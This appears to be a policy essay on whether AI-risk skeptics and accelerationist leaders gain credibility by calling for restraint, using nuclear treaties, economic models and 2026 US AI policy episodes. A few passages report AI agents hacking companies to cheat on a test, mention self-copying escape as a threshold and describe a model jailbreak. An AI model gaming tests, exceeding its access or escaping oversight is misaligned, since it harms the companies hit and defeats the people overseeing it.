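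Going overboard works when an ordinary sunk cost fails because it destroys some of what a leader faking restraint hoped to gain. An American president who had always favored faster AI development would need to make this kind of sacrifice. Spending a billion dollars on a safety institute would do little to reassure China, since a president who planned to cheat could spend it too. Letting foreign inspectors count the chips in American data centers would be more convincing because it would make secret training harder. A president with a long record of supporting restraint might be able to reassure China with a smaller sacrifice.

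Rodrik also found that rewards for reform can backfire. Larger aid gives a pretender more to gain by imitating a sincere reformer, which makes it harder for a sincere reformer to be believed. If China offered valuable trade concessions in return for an American halt, an insincere president would have more reason to announce one.

Doubt about a reform does damage even if the government is sincere. In Rodrik's model, people who expect tariffs to return buy imports while they are cheap and save too little, and the economy suffers just as it would if the reform had failed. The damage could even force a sincere government to abandon the reform. Something similar could happen with a halt in AI development. Companies that expected the halt to end within a year would spend heavily to keep their research teams and idle chips, and would press for it to end early.

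A review that Rodrik cites covered 37 attempts to liberalize trade in 19 countries and found that bold reforms were substantially more likely to survive than hesitant ones. This fits his theory, but governments with strong support can more easily be bold, and their reforms might have survived even if they had been hesitant.

### How four nuclear agreements ended

Nixon and Reagan each signed a major arms treaty with the Soviet Union. Barack Obama, who was not widely seen as a hawk, signed one with Russia and made a nuclear deal with Iran. Nixon's and Reagan's treaties each lasted about twice as long as Obama's treaty with Russia, and more than ten times as long as the United States stayed in the Iran deal.

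| Agreement | President who made it | Form | Period in effect for the United States | How that period ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Nixon | Treaty with no end date | October 1972 to June 2002 | George W. Bush withdrew |
| INF Treaty | Reagan | Treaty with no end date | June 1988 to August 2019 | Trump withdrew |
| Iran nuclear deal | Obama | Political agreement without a Senate vote on ratification | January 2016 to May 2018 | Trump withdrew |
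| New START | Obama | Treaty for ten years, with one extension of up to five | February 2011 to February 2026 | The treaty expired |

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defenses against nuclear missiles so that neither side could hope to strike first and then shoot down the missiles fired in return. In December 2001, Bush gave the six months' notice that the treaty required. He didn't accuse Russia of breaking it, but said it prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue states". When 32 members of the House of Representatives sued him for acting without Congress, a federal judge dismissed the case. A hawk had signed the treaty and the Senate had approved it, but it ended because a later president of the same party thought it was outdated.

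The INF Treaty, which most Senate Republicans had come to support in 1988, ended after a dispute about cheating. In 2014, the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. Trump gave the alleged violation as the reason for withdrawing, but he also complained that China had never joined and was free to build such missiles.

The Iran deal limited Iran's nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018. International inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but he objected that some of them would expire and that the deal didn't cover Iran's missiles. Patell and Guest admire the deal's "snapback" rule, under which a complaint of serious violations would restore United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But those sanctions would fall on Iran, so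 they did nothing to deter the United States from leaving. Britain, France and Germany used the rule against Iran in 2025.

New START capped the long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia could deploy. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never restarted, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. In February 2023, Russia suspended its compliance with the treaty because of American support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the caps (Breaking Defense, 2026). *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Vladimir Putin offered to observe the caps informally for another year, and that Trump first called this a good idea but never formally replied. Hours after the treaty expired, Trump called it "badly negotiated" and said that it was "being grossly violated" (DW, 2026).

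These endings seem at first to fit Schultz's third result. Nixon's treaty survived three later Republican presidents before George W. Bush ended it, and Reagan's survived two before Trump ended it. The Iran deal didn't survive the first change of party in the White House.

However, both hawks signed treaties with no end date, and Obama did not. New START's terms limited it to 15 years, whoever signed it, and it lasted all 15. The Iran deal was easy to leave because Obama, facing a hostile Republican Senate, had never made it a treaty. With only four cases, we can't separate the effect of the president's reputation from that of the legal form. That would require comparing hawks and doves who made the same kind of agreement with similar rivals at similar times.

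Other examples are mixed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States signed in 1968 under the Democrat Lyndon Johnson, is still in force. Trump, a hawk, signed a joint statement with North Korea's Kim Jong Un in Singapore in 2018, but their talks broke down the following year.

### Executive orders, handshakes and statutes

An executive order is easy to revoke, as Trump showed with Biden's order on AI. Schultz's reasoning suggests that an order from an accelerationist would be more likely to survive the next election, because a party that favored restraint would presumably keep it. Until then it would be less secure, because the president who signed it would be the person most tempted to cancel it and could do so without anyone's permission.

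A joint declaration by leaders is even weaker. In November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping declared in Shenzhen that nuclear war must never be fought, and they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that they set out no steps towards limiting their arsenals. Putin said that the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Leaders would lose very little by ignoring a similar declaration on AI. Companies also lose very little by breaking most of their voluntary promises, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026.

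A statute is harder for a president to undo than a treaty. Bush and Trump left treaties without asking Congress, but repealing a statute requires majorities in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. If Congress wrote an AI treaty's limits into American law, those limits could remain in force at home after a president abandoned the treaty. A hostile president could still enforce the law weakly or appoint officials who opposed it, so China would want inspections as well.

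An accelerationist president could do most for lasting restraint by persuading enough members of their own party to pass a statute. The president would have to act quickly, because in the worked example the leader loses interest as soon as the danger falls from 1.2 to below 1.1. The statute should also require steps that are slow to reverse. The two countries in the INF Treaty had destroyed thousands of missiles by the time it ended, so either would have had to build new ones. If the statute only required AI companies to stop training, they would keep all their chips and research and could start again the day after Congress repealed it.

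## Does the argument carry over from hawks to skeptics of AI risk?

Most research on acting against type is about hawks, but several writers have applied its findings to AI, usually with a Republican president or a China hawk in mind.

The plainest version of the argument comes from a reader of Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, who commented in the summer of 2026 on a plan for an international slowdown. The reader wrote that only Nixon could have opened relations with China, so a deal on AI would need a right-wing president with firm support from his own side and at least a little trust from the left. In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump Can Totally Reshape AI Race During China Visit. Here's How*, the AI researcher Patrick Dugan likened Trump and Xi's contacts on AI safety to Nixon's meeting with Mao. Dugan also thinks neither government believes in superintelligence the way the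 heads of AI companies do. That would make both governments skeptics of a sort, but he doesn't argue that their doubts would make a deal more believable.

Robert Wright comes closest to making that argument, in NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*. Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known as a China hawk, had said on a podcast that a treaty with China was "going to have to be on the table". Wright is not a hawk and would argue for a treaty on broader grounds, but he thinks Harris's case for one matters politically because Harris is a hawk.

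Others have similar hopes for different reasons. Mike Lyons, a combat veteran writing in RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026), credits Trump with "the credibility to propose rules that constrain both sides equally", but doesn't explain where that credibility comes from. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, base their hope on Trump's preference for deals that rest on shared interests rather than shared values. Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, argued in Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* that Republicans were better placed than Democrats to deal with major AI risks because they would treat the risks as a narrow technical problem, without attaching social causes. If Ball is right, reputation matters little, and a Democrat with an equally narrow program would do just as well.

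None of these writers tests whether skeptics of AI risk are more credible when they call for restraint. Applying the research on hawks to these skeptics is reasoning by analogy, and the two groups differ in a way that affects the result.

### Different tastes and different beliefs

The speed-leaning leader in Cukierman and Tommasi's model knows exactly how dangerous AI is and wants less restraint than the voter does at any level of danger. A skeptic of AI risk may instead have the same preferences as the voter but think the danger is unlikely.

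The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expressed a belief about the risk when, according to UnHerd (2025), he called the fear of AI killing humanity a "category error", since AI is only "math — code — computers". Jason Hausenloy reports a preference in RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025): Senator Ted Cruz of Texas said he would rather be turned into American paperclips than Chinese ones. Cruz was presumably joking, but he accepted the premise of a catastrophe and still chose the race. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) quotes Trump expressing both a belief and a preference in one answer to reporters in September 2026, when he said that people were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins with AI wins".

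Different things would change these people's minds. Proof that AI could kill everyone might persuade Andreessen, but not someone who would accept that risk to stay ahead of China. That person might change their mind if there were a reliable way to check that China had stopped, which would hardly interest Andreessen because he sees no reason for anyone to stop.

Another difference is that hawks can use their reputation more than once, because they are still hawks after making peace. A skeptic who becomes convinced of the danger has given up the belief that made the change of mind impressive, so their next warning is no more credible than one from anyone else who is worried.

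### How much evidence a skeptic needs

Suppose that everyone would back restraint once they put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent. People then differ only in their starting estimates, such as 2 percent for a skeptic and 15 percent for a worried person. The worried person's estimate is not extreme. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which AI researchers gave an average estimate between 15 and 20 percent and a median between 5 and 10.

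Writing the estimates as odds makes it easier to see what would change each person's mind. An estimate of 20 percent is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. When new evidence arrives, a careful reasoner multiplies their odds by how many times more likely that evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't.

| | Skeptic | Worried person |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 2% | 15% |
| Starting odds | 2 to 98, or 0.020 | 15 to 85, or 0.176 |
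| How many times likelier the evidence must be if the danger is real | 12.25 | 1.4 |
| New estimate of a listener who starts at 5% and learns that such evidence exists | 39% | 7% |

Before calling for restraint, the skeptic needs evidence that is about 12 times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. A listener who learns that evidence of exactly that strength exists raises their estimate of the danger from 5 percent to 39 percent and now backs restraint. The worried person needs only weak evidence, so learning that they have found enough raises the same listener's estimate only to 7 percent.

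The listener has to trust that the skeptic's 2 percent was a considered view. Narayanan and Kapoor have written at length about why they expect AI to stay controllable, so it would presumably take a lot to change their minds. A politician who has never thought about the subject might also say 2 percent, but might then become a believer after one frightening briefing or film, with almost no evidence for the change.

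The evidence also has to be new to the listener. Smith reports that in September 2026 Amodei called for slowing AI down because a swarm of AI agents had tried to cheat on a test by hacking several companies, and because AI might start improving itself without human help. Anyone who had read about the attack had already taken it into account, so Amodei's reaction shouldn't have moved them again. Self-improvement is different because Anthropic can watch for it in its own laboratories, so Amodei may have evidence that his listeners lack.

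### The skeptic converts late

Suppose one piece of evidence arrives each year, and each piece is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The worried person backs restraint after the first piece. The skeptic puts the probability of danger at only 14 percent after the third piece and backs restraint after the fourth, three years later than the worried person.

A listener who started at 5 percent and saw the first three pieces of evidence would be at 30 percent, well past the point of wanting restraint, while the skeptic still opposed it. The skeptic's silence, like the sparing testing firm's, is weak evidence about whether AI is safe.

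Another reader of Astral Codex Ten, a self-described skeptic of superintelligence, said AI would have to do one of three things to win their support for an international agreement: push annual economic growth above 10 percent, put more than 20 percent of workers out of a job, or create a proven security threat on the scale of a model developing a bioweapon in a lab. The reader argued that people who expect very fast progress should be content with this list, because they think at least one of these things is coming.

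A fair objection is that a skeptic's call for restraint might come too late. The INF Treaty took six years to negotiate, and it covered missiles that already existed and that inspectors could count. By the time AI had put a fifth of workers out of a job, governments might have very little time left to negotiate.

Still, publishing such a list is useful, and few skeptics do it. If a skeptic who has published one later converts, listeners can judge roughly how strong the evidence was and more easily spot a conversion made for other reasons. People may disagree about whether events have met the terms. For example, the same reader said that an AI agent escaping its confines in the real world and secretly copying itself would be a clear threshold. The agents that hacked several companies to cheat on a test did part of that, so a skeptic could accept the incident as a warning or point to what was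 missing.

### Known leanings, private knowledge and the power to refuse

Listeners can tell that someone is acting against type only if they know that person's usual leanings, and those of the most important people in American AI policy are hard to determine. Fortune (2026) calls David Sacks, who was Trump's adviser on AI until March 2026, a prominent accelerationist. But Fortune (2024) reported that he had apparently deleted posts that called the prospect of OpenAI succeeding in building human-level AI "a reason for concern". Trump's appointments make him look like a China hawk, but Ball told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, that Trump may be the most dovish president on China for quite some time. Brundage and Werner took Trump's remark in early 2025 about "the rabbit that gets away" as a sign that he understood the risk of losing control of AI. If listeners can't tell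 whether Trump started at 2 percent or at 15, they can't tell whether a call for restraint from him means a great deal or hardly anything.

Private knowledge is a problem too, because most people who have it are not skeptics. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, point out that AI companies know far more about their systems than the policymakers trying to govern them. In an interview on the Chinese news site Huxiu, *高市早苗顶回特朗普的一句话, 暴露美安全叙事最心虚的一环* (2026), Huang Jingyang, who teaches at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, guesses from Amodei's call to slow down that Anthropic ran into something in training that even its own staff found hard to understand. But Amodei had been warning about AI for years, so it may not have taken much to alarm him.

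The ideal messenger would be the head of a leading AI company who had always dismissed AI risk. Skeptical professors and politicians mostly read the same published research as everyone else. A president could learn more if companies let the government test their models before release, as Trump's 2026 order invites them to do.

The model also requires an audience that can say no and knows less than the leader. A president who wants an AI treaty or statute faces such an audience in Congress and among voters. A president who acts by executive order doesn't need their approval, and the people who can obstruct the order are often better informed than the president. Fortune reports that when Trump was about to sign an order on AI in May 2026, Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called him to object, and the signing did not go ahead.

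### Motives that imitate a change of mind

The rise in the listener's estimate from 5 percent to 39 assumes that only evidence could have moved the skeptic. Suppose such evidence would turn up 49 percent of the time if the danger were real and 4 percent of the time if it weren't, the same ratio of about 12. Now add a 10 percent chance that a skeptic who has found no such evidence announces a conversion anyway, for money or political advantage. The announcement then comes about 54 percent of the time if the danger is real and 14 percent of the time if it isn't. The listener's estimate rises only to 17 percent, which is too low for the listener to back restraint. Because real conversions are so rare, even a small chance of an ulterior motive removes most of the skeptic's advantage.

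One such motive is to protect companies that are already ahead. Huxiu presents Amodei's proposals, which include an exemption from competition law, as a bid by the leading companies to decide what AI safety means. Sacks similarly warns in Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) that voluntary standards could become compulsory and shut out open models, which anyone can download and run. The accusation is easier to believe when a rule places no burden on its sponsor. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed letting the government block models that failed independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. Such penalties would be largest for the biggest companies, including Anthropic, although the tests might still be harder for a small rival to pass.

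A hawk also has a motive to restrain only the rival. In Harris's view, the United States can be as cautious as the danger warrants either through a treaty that each side can verify or by trying to "degrade, deter, disrupt" China's ability to build AI. Proposing the treaty would be out of character for a hawk, but proposing sabotage would not, even if the stated purpose is safety. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) combines the two approaches, recommending a dialogue with China confined to safety, together with tighter export controls and the widest possible American lead. Its advice may be sound, but it would give Chinese officials no reason to think that a hawk had changed position.

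A president can also offer restraint to get something else in return. In 2018, according to Just Security, Trump reversed a ban on selling American parts to the Chinese telecom company ZTE in return for concessions that included a $1.4 billion fine. ChinaTalk's *Prestige on the Cheap* describes an offer of talks on AI safety as the only real leverage the American side brought to the May 2026 summit in Beijing. A president who makes such an offer may keep the bargain, but the offer isn't evidence that AI is dangerous.

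Politicians can also support restraint to win approval. Hausenloy openly appeals to Trump's hopes of a Nobel Peace Prize, and so does Salvador (2026) in *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*, published by a pro-Trump policy institute. Ball noted that Trump can read polls and knows that voters worry about AI. The more popular restraint becomes, the less we can conclude from a politician's support for it.

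### A better chance of success, but fewer attempts

Skeptics, like the hawks who stayed at home, achieve nothing if they don't try. As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 100 occasions to propose restraint. A safety advocate makes a serious attempt on 60 of them and succeeds in 7.8 percent of those attempts, for about 4.7 successes. If a skeptic's attempts succeed 28 percent of the time, the skeptic has to try on at least 17 of the 100 occasions to match the advocate.

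That comparison treats every success as equally valuable. Suppose the danger is severe on 20 of the 100 occasions and restraint is a mistake on the rest. An advocate who tries on all 20, with the usual success rate, has about 1.6 useful successes. The skeptic can match that by trying on just 6 of the 20. The skeptic's reluctance is therefore much less of a handicap if it mostly prevents unnecessary attempts. But if half of the skeptic's successes come too late to help, the skeptic needs twice as many attempts.

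Nobody knows the real rates, though there are complaints about both sides. Smith told Liron Shapira, a safety advocate, that advocates like him had a "nil" record of getting policy made. There is also little sign of skeptics willing to call for restraint. Wright found only one, Harris, who is an analyst rather than a president, and the accelerationists around Trump lobbied against a fairly modest order.

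Some attempts by advocates to win restraint may also make skeptics less likely to try later. Ball argues that the Biden administration, by repeatedly tying AI risk to bias, climate and other causes, turned many Republicans against AI safety, so much that some wanted to close the government's AI Safety Institute. But advocates can't simply wait for skeptics to act, because someone has to collect and publish the evidence that would change the skeptics' minds.

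### Would a skeptic ask for less?

In the worked example based on Cukierman and Tommasi's model, the speed-leaning leader proposes restraint of 1 only because the model allows no smaller amount. If free to choose any amount when the danger is severe, this leader would ask for 0.6, half of what the voter wants, and would still want less than the voter no matter how much evidence came in.

A skeptic who differs only in belief should ask for as much restraint as anyone else with the same estimate of the danger. But people who start with different estimates will still differ after seeing the same evidence. Evidence that raises the skeptic's estimate from 2 percent to 20 would raise a more worried person's from 15 percent to 68. The skeptic has just become willing to accept some limit, while the worried person may want a complete halt. If the skeptic writes the law, it will probably be the weakest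 law that someone with a 20 percent estimate would support.

American proposals partly fit this expectation. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, Sacks rejects an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The order Trump signed is voluntary. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg, quoted in The Week's *AI*, objects that his proposed working group would let technology executives "write the rules meant to police them".

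Ball's record is more encouraging. He calls himself a skeptic of regulation and wrote after the 2024 election that AI catastrophe was a matter for scientific study, not for imminent strict rules. Yet The Week also quotes an article in which he and Ben Buchanan, a former adviser to Biden, call for mandatory audits of developers' safety claims by independent experts under government oversight. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a federal bill that Ball proposed as similar in focus to California's and New York's laws on advanced AI. So a skeptic of regulation can end up proposing much the same rules as safety advocates, at least when the rules are fairly mild, as these are, and far short of a halt.

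A weak rule does the most harm when it replaces a stronger one. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. According to LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, the measure would have removed nearly all state rules aimed at AI and replaced them "with nothing". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it. A weak federal law that overrode state rules would be harder to defeat if its sponsor were a converted skeptic, because many voters would take the sponsor's support as proof that the law was strong enough.

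## Has acting against type made restraint credible in American AI politics?

Joe Biden's 2023 AI order required leading developers to share their safety test results with the federal government. Donald Trump revoked it within hours of returning to office in January 2025. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, writes that Trump counted the requirement among Biden's most "radical practices". That July, the administration promised in its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, to remove rules that slowed AI down. Yet in June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Ten days later, his Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that customers were already using.

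This is the closest American politics has come to testing the theory on AI. If the theory is right, people who thought the danger was exaggerated should have wondered what the president had learned.

### From repeal to review

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and support grew for government review. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. After Sacks and others objected to a draft order in May, Trump privately signed the final order on June 2. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, calls it a "scaled-back version". The draft had reportedly given the government 90 days with each new model, and the final order gave it 30.

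The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers only models that are good at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify. Developers may let the government examine a qualifying model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. The order states that it doesn't authorize any mandatory license or permit.

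The order seems to have been only partly against type. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order that Trump revoked. But it also describes a shift from safety, such as giving AI systems human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. The Action Plan had already called for evaluating advanced models for national security risks, so anyone who had read it closely would have been less surprised by the order.

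Trump's staff also played down the change. The White House said on social media that it was not overseeing AI models, as Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026) report in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. In Cukierman and Tommasi's model, a leader gains credibility by openly proposing something that voters know he dislikes. Voters who believed the White House would have thought Trump still opposed regulating AI, so they would have had no reason to ask what had changed his mind.

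### Eighteen days without Fable

The action of June 12 was compulsory. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government sent a letter that day barring all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable was a version of the same model with more safeguards, meant for general use. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

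Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented and identifies the document as an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department regularly sends such letters to companies exporting chips to China, without publishing them. The department published neither this letter nor its reasons for sending it.

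Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The method amounted to asking Fable to read code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that applying this standard to every company would essentially halt new releases.

An administration known for dismissing warnings about AI treated a model as dangerous, and a company known for issuing such warnings said it wasn't. Both were acting against type. In the earlier example of two testing firms, the jumpy firm's warnings were weak evidence but its reassurances were strong. Anthropic's reassurance was weaker evidence than that comparison suggests, because the company was losing sales every day that Fable was unavailable and would have had good reason to play down even a real danger.

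The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. DW reports that Anthropic had by then accepted conditions that included proactively finding and fixing security problems. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

Meanwhile OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI's Sam Altman called this "bad news". Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Conner argues that after June 12 no company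 could treat such a request as voluntary, and that the result is a licensing system Congress never authorized.

### Danger, security or a grudge

Some politicians and campaigners took the June order as an admission of danger. California Insider reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was pleased Trump had finally recognized "a real threat" but complained that a voluntary order would do almost nothing. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, warned that the next models would be more dangerous than Mythos. Both men already wanted stronger rules. A skeptic who became worried because Trump had acted would be better evidence for the theory, but no prominent example has emerged.

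Other safety-minded observers distrusted how the government had acted. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, points out that many advocates had long wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. But it calls the recall "entirely arbitrary" because the decision wasn't based on a formal test or agreed threshold. It also says it was hard to tell whether the administration was worried about safety or wanted to crush a company it disliked.

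There were grounds for that suspicion. Earlier that year, the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. An official told Axios that Fable had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own systems. That reason is sensible, but a government with a grudge could also have given it.

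The limits on GPT-5.6 are evidence about whether the June 12 letter reflected a security policy or a grudge against Anthropic, because the administration had no comparable quarrel with OpenAI. Suppose an observer starts out thinking the two explanations are equally likely. Suppose also that the chance of the government soon asking another company to hold back a powerful model was 60 percent if it had a security policy and 15 percent if it had a grudge. After the request to OpenAI, the observer should put the chance of a security policy at 80 percent.

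This calculation leaves out the possibility that the White House wanted power over the whole industry, which would explain its treatment of both companies. That is Conner's main fear. He concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he thinks Trump's record of punishing enemies leaves little reason to trust him.

Even an observer certain that security was the reason would have learned mainly that the government feared hackers. The June order's benchmark measures hacking ability, and the dispute over Fable was about people misusing it. Neither provides much evidence about whether AI could escape human control, so someone who doubted that before June had little reason to change their mind.

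Industry drew conclusions about the government more than about AI, and none of the reactions below suggests that businesses thought Trump had discovered a danger they had missed. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes companies that had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach as "reeling", with some wishing for a return to regulation like Biden's. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted a codified review process rather than case-by-case decisions. Stratfor, a political risk firm, warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals.

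### What secrecy does to the signal

The administration finished its framework for the voluntary reviews by early August. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already sued to get it. The government soon sent the group 132 pages of records. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), the AI researcher Gary Marcus wrote that almost nobody knew what the framework contained, and that Trump was regulating AI while loudly opposing its regulation.

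According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the White House's cyber office then declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the refusal, dated October 30, covered 60 pages, including the seven-page framework itself. The government cited exemptions for classified information, material that other laws keep secret, and privileged documents such as internal deliberations.

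In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) says it remains unclear which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether companies may still share their models with foreign governments.

Some secrecy is reasonable. Hackers could learn from a published benchmark which abilities worry the government most, and developers might train their models to score just below the threshold. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still reveal how many models it had examined and how many it had held back. Without those numbers, the public can't tell whether the government is more like the testing firm that raises alarms often or the one that rarely does. A decision to hold back a model would suggest a serious problem if the government had held back 2 out of 40, but would mean very little if it had held back 30.

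Secrecy also makes the policy easier to abandon. A president commits himself by making a promise that people can see him break. If the administration quietly raised its threshold or exempted a favored company, voters wouldn't know to punish it. They also can't check whether it treats companies equally, and showing that it does would be the simplest way to answer the charge that it is acting on a grudge.

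Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department could end the speculation about Anthropic by explaining what the threat was, what the company had to do about it, and whether other models had similar weaknesses. The department could have left out the technical details of the jailbreak.

### Republicans against Republicans

Hassett is the best example in this episode of an official acting against type. He was the chief economic adviser in an administration committed to cutting regulation, yet he proposed treating AI models like new drugs. But his remark didn't commit the administration to anything, and the order Trump signed fell far short of his proposal. Sacks, by then outside the White House, opposed the idea.

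Conservatives outside the White House were divided too. BGR called the voluntary framework "a workable starting point". *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post at the Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the order had created an involuntary approval system for models, and treated the limits on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. In Congress, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released a large legislative proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative research group, contrasts her with Representative Jay Obernolte of California, who is known for working closely with the industry and was reportedly discussing a federal framework with the White House. Josh Hawley introduced his bill on testing advanced AI well before Mythos appeared, so his support for limits in 2026 was not surprising.

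A party's change of position is less convincing when the party is divided. In Cukierman and Tommasi's election model, voters can't tell whether a party has moved because of new facts or because of its internal politics. The Blaze's *After fierce debate, Trump opts for federal controls in AI development* presented the June order as the outcome of an argument within the right. Readers who accepted that account could attribute the order to Sacks's side losing influence, without believing that AI had become more dangerous.

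The change came a few weeks after Mythos, which suggests that new facts were part of the explanation. But Anthropic had announced Mythos publicly. People who found the announcement alarming didn't need Trump to interpret it for them, and those who thought it was marketing could suppose he had fallen for it.

### Do voters still need an unlikely messenger?

In October 2026, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, told AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, that AI was developing too fast. In Cukierman and Tommasi's model of a referendum, who calls for restraint stops mattering once voters think severe danger is likely enough. The threshold in their worked example is a probability of one third. The poll could be read as evidence that Americans have passed that point.

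The question was different, though, because a person can think AI is moving too fast and still put the chance of severe danger at 5 percent. They may be worried about jobs, electricity bills or what chatbots do to children. In a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll reported in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group.

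Voters can be concerned about AI and still oppose a particular rule. In the worked example, the existing rules were at 0 on the policy line and restraint was at 1. A voter whose ideal policy is 0.3 would tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast, but would choose the existing rules over restraint because they are 0.3 away and restraint is 0.7 away. The same voter would accept a milder rule at 0.4, perhaps testing before release, whoever proposed it.

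Winning public support for mild limits therefore probably doesn't require an unlikely messenger. Winning support for a halt in development might, because many people who want AI to go somewhat slower may still think a halt goes too far.

Other polls had similar results. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 survey in which most voters preferred stricter rules, even if that might let China take the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters. But *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026) found that even Trump voters, who were generally more optimistic about AI than Kamala Harris's voters, were skeptical of letting it develop without government safeguards. Dean Ball said Republican voters were "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome".

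These surveys don't ask people to give anything up. Someone who tells a pollster that safety matters more than beating China may feel differently once a rule delays a product they use, or once a Chinese company releases something better. An adviser who had always put beating China first might still help then by reassuring voters that the rule was worth keeping.

Party loyalty could soon complicate the effect of acting against type. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies about the same way in 2024, but by 2026 Republicans had become more favorable and Democrats had almost nothing good to say about them. If that continues, Republicans may come to oppose AI rules mainly because Democrats want them. A Republican who called for restraint would then matter more, but for partisan reasons.

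According to Particle's *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes*, an experiment by Politico and Public First found that the median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill that Trump endorsed. Endorsements from other Republican lawmakers had a smaller effect. Endorsing higher taxes is about as far against type as a Republican can go, but these supporters may have trusted Trump without deciding that the country needed the money. If he endorsed a halt in AI development, many might likewise accept it without coming to see AI as more dangerous. Trump's opponents would forgo about $33 a month in savings to resist a bill he endorsed, so his endorsement might also reduce existing support for a halt.

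### What the midterms can show

Trump's party restricted AI in June 2026, and Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins that November. This might look like Cukierman and Tommasi's expectation effect, in which a party that favors fast AI development embraces restraint, which convinces voters of the danger and drives them to the party that had warned of it.

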